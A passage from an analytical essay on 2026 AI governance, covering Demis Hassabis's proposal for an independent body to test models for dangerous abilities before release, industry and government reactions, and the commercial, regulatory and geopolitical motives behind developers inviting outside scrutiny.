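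### A standards body without the government

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed in July that an outside standards body test developers' models for dangerous abilities up to 30 days before release. Hindustan Times' *‘Future is not yet written’* reports that he described developers as caught in an "extremely intense, multilayered commercial and geopolitical race" that was outpacing their understanding of the technology. Developers would pay for the body, the US government would back it, and a board with a majority of independent members would run it. Participation would be voluntary at first.

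Thirty days would be longer than METR had with any model whose testing time it published, though "up to" would also allow a much shorter test. A shared body could also ease the pressure from rivals' launch dates, since every member would have to wait for the same test.

The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the proposal within a day, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Amodei agreed with the direction but preferred a federal agency with the legal power to block unsafe models. Hassabis wanted the body to test Chinese models too, but didn't explain how it would get their developers to submit them.

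Google, OpenAI and Anthropic later went ahead with plans for their own body without government oversight, and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Hassabis had modelled his proposal on a Wall Street watchdog that industry pays for but the government supervises. There was no sign by the end of November that the companies' body had opened. If it does, its independence will depend heavily on who appoints its board and whether it can publish a result that one of its founders dislikes.

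### Why developers invited scrutiny

The July incidents explain part of what followed. Amodei named the Hugging Face attack as a reason for pacing, and METR and Redwood investigated it. These responses look like search triggered by a failure. Other steps fit that pattern less well. Anthropic had started METR's review of its pace earlier in the year because it expected faster progress. Hassabis had spent months briefing officials and other executives before he published his plan. Amodei also said that no incident prompted the November delay.

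Staff may also have pushed the companies to invite outside scrutiny. CNBC notes that Amodei's September essay came after researchers had left Anthropic and spoken publicly about the risk to human survival. Developers compete for researchers, so many resignations over safety would threaten a company's competitive position. Competition would then give companies a reason to invite outsiders in, at least where employees care who checks the work.

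Some executives may have expected regulation and wanted to shape it. TechCentral links Hassabis's plan to the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 model a month earlier, which showed that Washington could switch off an advanced system overnight. Developers might well prefer a predictable test to a sudden shutdown. OpenAI presented its four assessors as fulfilling the White House accord. But the accord was voluntary, and Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", so they can't have been very afraid of a strict federal law that autumn. They may have worried more about the Federal Trade Commission's investigation of the leading developers.

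The stock-market listing is harder to assess. Sceptics described the September essay as marketing ahead of Anthropic's offering. Alberto lists this among several readings before choosing to take Amodei at his word. A reputation for care could have attracted investors and reassured regulators. But METR's report came out two weeks before the listing and found that one of the company's public reports had understated a risk. A company concerned only with its image would probably have waited to publish it, although investors could also learn from it that Anthropic was moving remarkably fast.

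Anthropic's six-week delay came eleven days after the company listed its shares, too late to affect how much money it raised. The shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. The essay was not the only news about AI that week, so the rise may have had other causes, but investors evidently did not treat the delay as a disaster. If that reaction is typical, leading developers have more room to slow down than their executives may fear.

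Amodei acknowledges that critics have also accused Anthropic of seeking regulation that would protect it from competitors. Large companies can bear the cost of scrutiny more easily than small ones. If hosting evaluators cost $30 million a year, that would be 0.05 per cent of revenue for a company earning $60 billion and 10 per cent for one earning $300 million. Hassabis would exempt start-ups and academic systems, which answers much of the objection, though a start-up might lose its exemption just as it became a serious rival. Amodei's proposals would also place some burden on Anthropic. He opposes weakening developers' liability for the harm they cause, and wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws than Congress, as thezvi notes with approval.

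The suspicion is strongest in China. The Global Times, in a passage that Alberto quotes, called the proposed slowdown an attempt to hold back Chinese AI through technological barriers and "regulatory monopolies". Amodei's essays give Chinese readers some grounds for suspicion, since he wants to keep export restrictions on China while asking its government to cooperate on safety. Chinese developers that see outside testing as a way to keep them behind have little reason to let American evaluators examine their models, or to believe what those evaluators report about other developers' models.
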